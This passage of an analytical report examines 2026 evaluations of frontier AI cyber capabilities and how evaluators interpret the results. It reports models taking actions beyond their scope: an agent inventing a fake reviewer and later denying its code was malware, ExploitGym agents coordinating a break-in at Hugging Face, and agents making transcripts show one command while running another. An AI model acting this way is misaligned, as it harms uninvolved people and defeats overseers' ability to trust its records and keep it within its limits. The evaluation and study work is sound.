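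AISI makes the mistake easy, though, by calling its findings a "conservative estimate" of the models' capabilities. Only some of the differences between the test and reality make the findings conservative. A limited budget holds a model back, but the router error and the lack of a security team made the test easier.

Haigh also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK corporate networks on their own. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy is probably better protected than many of these networks. A criminal who wants a ransom may not care which company pays it. If 5% of networks were vulnerable, an attacker who tried 50 at random would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

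### Models that exhaust the longest tasks

Before Zero Energy, AISI had already run short of tasks that were hard enough. It tracks progress with a time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's for coding. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI later estimated 4.7 months, and a government notice, Wired-GOV's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, gave four months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the eight-month rate and almost 6 at the 4.7-month rate.

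Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's earlier trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Once a model passes almost every task, further improvement hardly changes its score, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

The estimates become so wide because they depend heavily on how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of eight-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 19 to 1, and an evaluator wants to know the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If the odds halve with every doubling of task length, they reach even at 8 × 19 = 152 hours. If they fall to a quarter instead, they reach even at 8 × √19, or about 35 hours. With no tasks longer than eight hours, the evaluator has to use shorter tasks to infer how fast the odds fall, and the model almost never fails those.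 If the model succeeds on every task, the data give no upper limit on the task length at which its odds would be even.

In a separate post, AISI reports that raising an agent's computing budget also changes how fast frontier models seem to improve. To compare an old model fairly with a new one, evaluators therefore need to give both the same budget, or plot how each model's success changes with the budget.

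The Zero Energy range went from too hard to too easy in one generation of models, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Completion rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, because both finished every run, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 36% as long and cost 39% as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

AISI cannot easily fix this by building harder networks. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than AISI's own estimate of the doubling time, so by the time a new range opens, the best models may have twice the horizon of those it was designed to challenge. CursDeGuvernare reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts, although AISI kept raising them during the year. An easier option would be to cut the token budget on an existing range until the models begin to fail, and then report how many tokens they need. AISI could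 also add defenders gradually and see when the success rate falls.

The ceiling also weakens AISI's broader statement, quoted in The Jakarta Post, that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. This may well be true, but if the best models always pass the tests, the results would be the same whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

### Whether OpenAI and Irregular disagree about Astra

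OpenAI and Irregular seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's experts saw the model break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws, while Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened targets".

Irregular's main evidence comes from FrontierCyber, whose targets are current products with no planted flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

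| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Zero successes on the seven Elite challenges is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 41%, if those challenges are a fair sample of similar targets.

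Irregular did find serious attacks on real products. Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server. The latest release at the time had the same flaw. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app that was allowed only to read text messages to change or delete them.

A third attack is the easiest to compare with OpenAI's findings. Astra exploited an unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Irregular notes that an attack on an ordinary installation would also have to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

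These findings are compatible. Irregular reports what it observed and does not claim that Astra could never defeat a fully hardened target. OpenAI also gave the model web access, which Irregular did not, and dozens of subagents. A target that withstands one level of effort may not withstand a greater one.

They may still disagree about the word "hardened", since Irregular's post does not define "fully hardened". If it means an official release with its normal protections on, OpenAI's browser qualifies, and OpenAI has shown that Astra can sometimes break such a target. If Irregular means something stricter, such as protections that a security-conscious organisation would add, Astra might fail against those targets even with OpenAI's setup. The label is also too coarse to show progress. In June, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with well-defended targets, according to Help Net Security's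 *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Irregular's verdict on Astra was similar, although Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges.

The two organisations could settle most of this by exchanging test conditions. Irregular could attack OpenAI's browser with its own setup, and OpenAI could run Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges with its 64 subagents and web access. If Astra solved some of the Elite challenges, effort would explain much of the difference in results. If it solved none but still broke the browser, the Elite targets would probably be harder than the browser. Both organisations could run these tests privately and publish which protections were on without naming the products.

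For now, OpenAI's result is stronger evidence that the ability exists. Irregular's covers many more targets, so it is better evidence of how widely the ability extends. Astra left most of the Medium and Hard targets unsolved. OpenAI reported the more alarming finding, so the usual worry that a developer will understate the danger of its own product applies less here, although a reputation for powerful models also has some commercial value.

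### The reported divergence on GPT-6.2 Astra

The evaluators again seem to differ on the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the newsletter thezvi's summary of OpenAI's safety report, AISI placed the model on the frontier for cyber, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

A model can be among the best in the world without being better than its predecessor, if the predecessor was also among the best. AISI's completion rates on Zero Energy show no improvement either, because both models finished every time.

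Irregular's hardest challenges have the opposite problem, because tasks that neither model can solve can't be used to tell which is stronger. The newer model did clearly better on OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws, where the score could still rise or fall. This result and the shorter times on Zero Energy make a moderate improvement the most likely explanation. Refusals or different settings could also have lowered the newer model's scores in Irregular's tests. An evaluator could check by comparing the two models only on challenges that GPT-6 Astra solved in some runs but not all.

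### Combining mixed results

GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of FrontierCyber, averaged 59% on Irregular's long scenarios and finished every uninterrupted run of Zero Energy. Averaging these scores would be meaningless because the tests measure different things. It is more useful to split an attack into stages and ask which tests provide evidence about each stage.

The evidence that Astra can find new flaws is strong, because two organisations saw it do so in different real products. Zero Energy is good evidence that Astra can spread through a network, but it covers only one network. Irregular's scenarios add support, since Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10. The evidence on getting in from outside is mixed. Flaws in databases and browsers could provide a way in, but the router error removed that stage from the one test that would have linked it to the rest of the attack. The evidence is weakest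 on evading live defenders, because it comes only from narrow exercises.

Agreement between evaluators is stronger evidence when their tests could have gone wrong in different ways. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular used different targets and scoring, and all found that Sol fell well short of Astra, so a fault in one test is unlikely to explain the result. However, AISI and Irregular both kept their tests offline. If that held Astra back, both would have underestimated it and could still have agreed.

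Real attacks provide a check on evaluations that cyber ranges cannot. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's live systems in July, so at least some models can breach a real company. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Qubit reports that the UK attack disabled several online benefits services for days and that the government had not named the attacker. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model carried out the intrusion or helped someone write a convincing email. If investigators published which steps the AI performed and how long it went unnoticed, evaluators could compare that record with what they had expected from their range results.

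## How evaluators interpret unauthorised actions by a model

A capability score does not show what a model might attack without being told to. Evaluators study this in purpose-built simulations. In the summer of 2026, they also learned about it by accident when models in cyber tests attacked real people and companies.

### From one action to a propensity

The sentence "the model attacked a company without permission" runs several claims together. Evaluators can separate them by asking what evidence supports each one.

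| Level | Main evidence | Common source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Action: what the model did | Commands, messages, network traffic | Whether a failed or partial attempt counts |
| Authorisation: whether it was allowed | The instructions and rules of the test | The instructions may not cover what the model did |
| Understanding: what the model took the situation to be | Its reasoning and later actions | Reasoning can be missing or misleading |
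| Propensity: how often it acts this way in given circumstances | Many runs | Runs may affect each other, and other circumstances may give another rate |

An accident at Irregular shows why evaluators need to separate what a model did from what it tends to do. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and asked them to hack a fictional target. A configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, and the target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The model clearly took these actions, and the site's owner had not authorised them. But Irregular had told it to attack a target of that name and said that nothing outside the environment was reachable, so the break-in is very weak evidence that the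 model tends to exceed its instructions.

Authorisation is harder to judge when the instructions don't mention the action. In a test by AISI in July, the prompt listed the networks the model could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI had switched on internet access so that models could download tools, but did not tell them what else they could use it for. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside service providers and opened a server in its test environment to the public internet. According to OpenAI, AISI counted this as unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the range and because the task did not require it. The first reason is stronger, because a model that is still looking for a solution can't know which steps the solution requires.

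Evaluators may differ even in how they describe the action. Sol's server held attack code for a known flaw, but the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. One evaluator might record this as an attempted attack and another as only preparation for one.

Whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule is the hardest thing to establish, because its written reasoning may not mention the rule. AISI uses "cheating" for actions outside the scope of a task, and every model it has tested for this attempted to cheat. The models often did not reason about cheating beforehand and did not reliably report it when asked. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that a model was unaware of a rule just because its reasoning does not mention it.

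### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim relies on, so the victim installs malicious code along with it. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises OpenAI's account of outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks on maintainers, the people who look after open-source software and decide which changes to accept. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

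The share of challenges in which one model took an unauthorised action is not comparable with the share of runs in which another model did. A model may attempt one challenge several times, and the challenge could count as affected after an unauthorised action in only one of those runs. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know which share is reported.

Suppose one model completes an unrequested attack in 14 of 48 runs (29.2%) and another in 3 of 48 (6.3%). If the runs are independent, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.006, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker if the runs repeat only a few scenarios.

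A rate of completed attacks also reflects both propensity and skill. In the same example, the first model might have begun an attack in 15 runs and finished 14, while the second began one in 12 and finished 3. The two models would then be almost equally inclined to start an attack. Evaluators would see this if they counted attacks begun and attacks completed separately.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest the opposite of AISI's. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer unauthorised transactions and fewer attempts to get around controls in browsing and office work.

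Both sets of results can be right, because a model's propensities depend on its circumstances. Ordinary coding seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas a simulation built to study such attacks may well give it one. AISI's results are more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra for security testing, and OpenAI's to one that wants help with office software. Neither set supports the general claim that Astra respects limits better or worse than Sol.

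### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The July test in which Sol opened its server to the internet produced a much more serious case. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. The models had live internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It also stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, because the internet access was deliberate.

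The 16% obtained by dividing 19 by 122 is not a meaningful rate. According to AISI, the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. After submitting its code, the agent used a false reviewer, emails to maintainers and later denials to try to get that code accepted. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the episode, which covers more than 34 hours. The total also depends on how an evaluator divides the episode, since the agent's five file transfers could count as one action or five.

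Counting affected runs avoids this problem. Sol's two actions fell in a single run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The intervals assume that each run was independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Sol's one affected run involved an access token that another developer's model had made public. Without that token, Sol might have had no affected runs.

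The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows, and AISI seems right to warn that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Evaluators could give each run its own simulated internet and erase it afterwards, so that nothing one model leaves behind can influence the next.

### Explanations for the same behaviour

The Mythos 5 episode has several possible explanations, and each predicts something different about what would happen if the evaluator changed the test.

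| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | State that the internet is for downloading tools only and that outside people and accounts are off limits | The actions stop |
| Belief that the setting was simulated | Vary the signs that the people and systems are real | Stronger signs make the actions rarer |
| Pursuit of the score | Provide a permitted solution, or tell the model that the run will not count | The actions become rarer |
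| Disregard of a known limit | State the limit and have the model restate it before it starts | The actions continue |

More than one can be true. A model may break a rule it understands because doing so helps its score.

Unclear scope partly explains the unauthorised actions. AISI had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) because it had not been clear that well-trained models needed such an instruction. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. This explanation is persuasive for Sol's registrations with outside providers, which a human tester with the same instructions might also have made. It is less persuasive for Mythos 5, which invented a reviewer to deceive a maintainer, because that deception had nothing to do with downloading tools.

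Mythos 5 may also have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses led the model to two developers unconnected with the task. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that the developers were real.

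When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then planned to post support from its second account a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. This cover-up is strong evidence of planning but little evidence of whether the agent believed the people were real. A model that thought it was playing an attacker in a realistic simulation would have the same reason to deceive the simulated maintainer.

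AISI thinks the agent acted this way to complete the task, and the prompts may have added to the pressure. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that every solution required going out of scope. But in others, the agent exceeded its scope even though it had the instructions needed for a permitted solution. Comparing how often the prompt was faulty in the 10 runs where the agent exceeded its scope and in the other 112 would show how much the fault mattered.

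Two related works on finding the causes of misbehaviour follow a similar approach. *Model Incrimination* draws possible motives from a model's written reasoning, then tests them by changing the environment. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports a case in which the language model DeepSeek R1 deceived someone to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it, a motive that the deception alone would not have revealed.

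The same post warns that a change to the environment may alter more than the researcher intended. If AISI added a rule against contacting maintainers, the rule might also suggest to the model that someone was watching for such contact, and its behaviour could improve because of that suggestion rather than the prohibition itself. To test for this, AISI could word the rule in several ways and include a control prompt with an irrelevant rule of the same length.

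The evaluator could also test Astra's understanding of what it is allowed to do by randomly answering yes, answering no or not replying when it asks for permission. If Astra stopped after a refusal but not after silence, it might be treating silence as consent. If it carried on equally often after both, unclear scope would be a poor explanation for its unauthorised actions.

To study whether a model believes its situation is real, the evaluator has to use simulated people. One option is to pause the run just before the harmful step, copy it, and ask the copy whether the maintainer is real, so that the question doesn't influence the original run. The copy may not answer honestly, so the evaluator should compare its answer with how the model behaves when the simulation is made to look more or less real.

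### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an exploit-development benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in an internal software store. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used credentials they had found on the internet, gained the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

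OpenAI investigated the incident and also described earlier misconduct during training and a later compromise of its own systems. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI as a single team. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, almost entirely in the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done or how the behaviour arose in training.

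OpenAI could remove confidential material from the team's report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's early view that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues investigated and concluded instead that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

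The order of events supports this conclusion. Before the attack, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they did not need to steal any. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to make a false solution look legitimate. OpenAI had not used the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

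The counts of motives are less conclusive. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' reasoning and did not check its results in detail. About 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, and the investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The agents also shared a message board, so many may have picked up their reasons from a few influential messages.

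The evidence that agents disregarded a known limit is much better here than in AISI's test. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found agents acknowledging that their actions were not intended, and none concluding that the attack was part of the task. One agent reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another called what it had found a real security breach, so a belief that it was in a simulation is unlikely to explain its actions.

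The agents did observe some limits. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner on the grounds that this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. A model can evidently respect one boundary while crossing another that most people consider more serious.

Some agents may have been confused about authority and treated messages from other agents as instructions, since they received assignments from one another and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Running the agents again without the message board, or with a clear statement that other agents have no authority, would help test this. However, about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and the investigators could not query it. They could experiment on Sol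 instead, but the results would mainly show how Sol behaves rather than how that model did.

The 700 participants are also difficult to convert into a rate. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, but they were surrounded by others that were already cheating. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents in total, 700 would be only 3.5%, but that total would include many agents that never found the board. Neither rate measures independent decisions, because the agents joined after reading about one another's successes.

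Even the transcripts are an incomplete record of the agents' actions, because the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

Because of the break-in, the ExploitGym scores of the agents involved can't be used to measure what one agent can do on its own. An agent might have succeeded because of another agent's work, or failed because it used its budget on the attack or deliberately crashed its own run to gain information for the others. Other runs can still count if the evaluator can show that they stayed isolated.

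The attack is still evidence of what hundreds of agents could do together, some of them with enough budget to run for days, but it does not show that one Sol agent could have done the same alone.

### The choice of words

People who agree about what the models did still disagree about how to describe it. One reason for caution is that words such as "intended" and "deceived" suggest a state of mind that nobody has established. If Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, "it targeted real people" describes the result accurately but misrepresents what the model was trying to do. Scientific American reports that AISI called the behaviour "potentially deceptive" in its technical report. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, offers a simpler description, in which a system trying very hard to finish its task may find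 it useful to hide information or influence the evaluator.

The opposing worry is that neutral language can hide what matters for safety. Wijk and colleagues give an example from their investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a label that made it look like a routine diagnostic. The AI system that summarised the episode for them did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI writes of "model activity" that went beyond "intended testing boundaries", a description that covers both a model that mistook a real website for a simulated one and a model that used a leaked token. The shared description makes it harder to see why those cases call for different remedies.

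Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The term describes the pattern without implying malice. It fits a model that goes too far in pursuit of its task, but is less apt when an agent has acknowledged a limit and crossed it anyway, because the problem is then more than badly worded instructions.

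Evaluators can describe a model's actions bluntly while being careful about what they claim it believed. "The model invented a reviewer to win approval for malicious code" requires no theory of the model's beliefs, and it is more alarming than "unsanctioned activity". Evaluators can also fairly call a false message "deceptive" if it was designed to mislead its reader, as long as they say that the word describes the message. A claim that a model knew it was breaking a rule needs more support, such as reasoning in which the model states the rule before taking the forbidden action. The evidence on some of the Hugging Face agents meets that standard, but the published evidence on Mythos 5 does not show that it knew its targets were real.

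## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is unclear

A developer has to choose safeguards for a model even when its cyber tests give conflicting results. Two evaluators who accept the same results can classify the model differently if they disagree about how much evidence a classification needs.

### Three standards of proof

An evaluator can ask for any of three levels of proof before treating a model as past a capability threshold:

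- Crossing demonstrated: the model has done what the threshold describes, and little room for doubt remains.
- Crossing more likely than not: the probability that the model has the ability is above 50%.
- Crossing not ruled out: the probability may be well below 50%, but it is still too high to ignore.

A developer that treats a threshold as crossed when the probability that a model has crossed it is "too high to ignore" needs to give a figure for that probability. No test can bring the probability down to zero, so without a figure the developer could apply this standard to every model or to none.

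The choice of standard also determines the burden of proof. A developer that waits for a demonstration will treat the model as below the threshold if even one step of an attack is missing, whereas a developer that acts on any capability it cannot rule out needs positive evidence that the model lacks the capability before treating it as below the threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex under each standard

The choice of standard matters for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, because its results were mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyber incidents that caused severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested each skill with one benchmark.

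On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the model did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it succeeded 90% of the time. It passed 12 of OpenAI's 15 cyber range scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. Irregular found average success rates of 86% on network attack and 53% on evading detection, but the model solved none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

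These results do not show that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold. One route to High is automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI concedes that its ranges lacked the monitoring and defences of such a target. The other route is automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, but CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI's own experts consider the flaws it includes relatively straightforward. The pass mark on the ranges was also low, since one success in 16 attempts was enough. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time.

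Whether the model had more likely than not reached High is a matter of judgement. It completed one attack over unreliable connections that no earlier OpenAI model had handled reliably, and another for which earlier models had needed hints. But it failed all of Irregular's long scenarios, which suggests that it could not yet run a complicated attack alone. An evaluator might reasonably put the probability at about a third, or above a half if they trusted the ranges more.

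A probability of a third is much too high to dismiss, and the model's failures do little to lower it. Zero successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17% (one-sided 95% bound). In the scenario on evading detection software, the model at first succeeded by deleting the alerts it had set off, using a credential that the designers had accidentally exposed. It failed only after OpenAI blocked that method.

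| Standard | Classification of GPT-5.3-Codex | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing demonstrated | Below High | No success shown against reasonably hardened targets |
| Crossing more likely than not | Below High, if the probability is about a third | Strong range results, but no long scenario solved |
| Crossing not ruled out | High | All three benchmarks passed, and the failures are weak evidence of inability |

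### Precautionary classification

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, because it could not rule that level out, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it the first model that "hits" High. That wording implies that OpenAI had established the ability. A developer could prevent this confusion by publishing the standard of proof next to the level.

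The decision was expected. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. The score of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI judged that the November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was still below High, but it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

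OpenAI used "canary thresholds", benchmark scores that serve as a warning, to decide whether it could rule out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three benchmarks. OpenAI calls reaching all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

Requiring a model to pass all three benchmarks makes sense if an attacker needs all three skills, but it can make a precautionary rule too lenient. Suppose each benchmark detects 90% of the models that have the relevant skill, and the benchmarks' errors are independent. Only 73% of models with all three skills would then pass all three benchmarks. OpenAI would classify the other 27% as below High unless other evidence persuaded it otherwise.

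GPT-5.2-Codex may have been a close case. OpenAI judged that it was not consistent enough to reach the High capability threshold. The model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, three points below its successor. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so the two scores correspond to about 89 and 92 successes out of 102, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If this benchmark was decisive, OpenAI had little basis for ruling out High for one model and not the other. A model that narrowly misses a threshold may still have the capability, so a narrow miss is a reason for more testing.

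### When precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory can set how probable a crossing must be to count as "not ruled out". Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss if the model has crossed the threshold and the developer has not applied them. Assume for now that the safeguards work perfectly.

With safeguards, the developer pays C. Without them, the expected loss is p × L. Safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

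p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If L is twenty times C, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed whenever the probability that the model has crossed it exceeds 5%. If that probability is one in three, the expected loss from going without safeguards is 6.7C, so precaution is clearly right even though the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

This version counts C whether or not the safeguards turn out to be necessary. Counting C only when they turn out to be unnecessary gives C/(C + L), which is 4.8% in the same example. The difference is too small to matter when L is much larger than C.

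L is an average, so it already includes the chance that nothing bad happens. If a model past the threshold had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage when unprotected, L would be $2 billion. Safeguards costing $100 million would then be worthwhile if the probability that the model had passed the threshold was above 5%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on which harm the developer considers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss makes L only $10 million, so safeguards costing $100 million would not be worthwhile for that harm alone, even if the developer were certain that the threshold had been crossed.

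Some of the costs of precaution are public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. The company also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. It does not put a monetary value on the delay or on the harm it hoped to prevent, so outsiders cannot work out C/L. If OpenAI published its probability that a model had crossed the threshold, they could still infer a limit on that ratio, because a company that adopts safeguards at a probability of 10% is acting as if L were at least ten times C.

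### What the simple rule leaves out

Real safeguards prevent only a fraction e of the loss, so they are worth their cost when p exceeds C/(eL). If L is twenty times C, the cut-off rises from 5% to 10% when safeguards prevent only half the loss.

A developer with poor safeguards has no less reason to worry. At a probability of 40%, releasing the model without safeguards would cost 8C on average. Safeguards that prevent half the loss reduce this to 5C, including their own cost. If holding the model back would cost 3C and prevent the loss entirely, the developer should hold it back. The simple rule misses this option because it compares only releasing the model with safeguards and releasing it without them.

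A developer can also run more tests before deciding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or an outside evaluation. Such a test is worth running only if its result could change the decision.

In the earlier example, a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability. If it fails a test that detects 95% of capable models, the chance falls to 2%, which is below the 5% cut-off, so the developer could remove the safeguards. This test would save about 0.4C on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. If the model instead fails a test that detects only 60% of capable models, the chance falls only to 15%, which is still above the cut-off. The developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result of this weaker test, so it is useless for this decision even if it is free.

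Whichever test it runs, the developer should keep the safeguards on until it has the results, because it can remove them later if they prove unnecessary but cannot undo an attack.

Some losses are hard to value in money. People disagree about whether deaths should be valued that way, and nobody has good data on how much harm would follow if hospitals or power companies lost their systems for weeks. An evaluator can try several values of L and see whether the decision changes. If precaution is right at every plausible value, the evaluator doesn't need an exact one.

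The rule also treats the cost and the loss as if they fell on the same people. In practice, the developer pays for most of the safeguards, while other people suffer most of the harm. If a company expected to bear only a tenth of L, its own loss in the example would be 2C instead of 20C. It would then save money by waiting until the probability reached 50%, so "more likely than not" could seem a sensible standard to a company that ignores most of the harm to others.

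Small companies have an especially strong incentive to wait, though their models can be as dangerous to the public as those of larger companies. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director of the evaluator METR, notes that some companies do frontier research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might take the whole team away from research.

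### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It reached this view after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described this as a preliminary finding, not yet a classification.

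In February, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, and it immediately treated the model as High. When it said the same about the Critical level in August, it strengthened the safeguards but did not assign that level.

The distinction mattered because OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to halt further development of a model that reached Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Whether it was obliged to halt all development of the model depends on whether a model that might be Critical counts as having reached that level, and on whether the controls OpenAI announced that day were specific enough to satisfy the condition. The framework left both questions open.

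On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The main new evidence was the model's success on recent V8 flaws and in the expert-led tests. These results demonstrated that Astra could sometimes break well-protected products, but the definition requires that it can break "many" critical systems, which they did not demonstrate. The overall classification is therefore closer to "more likely than not" than to "demonstrated".

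Acting early gave OpenAI 25 days of stricter controls on a model it later judged to be Critical. If it had waited for the second finding, staff could have kept using the model in environments that OpenAI considered insufficiently secure. This is one case in favour of precaution, though the same company made both judgements.

### Safety margins and early warnings

A safety margin is the gap between the level of ability at which a developer acts and the level at which it thinks serious danger begins. The margin has to allow for errors in the test and for improvement in the AI system's ability before the next test.

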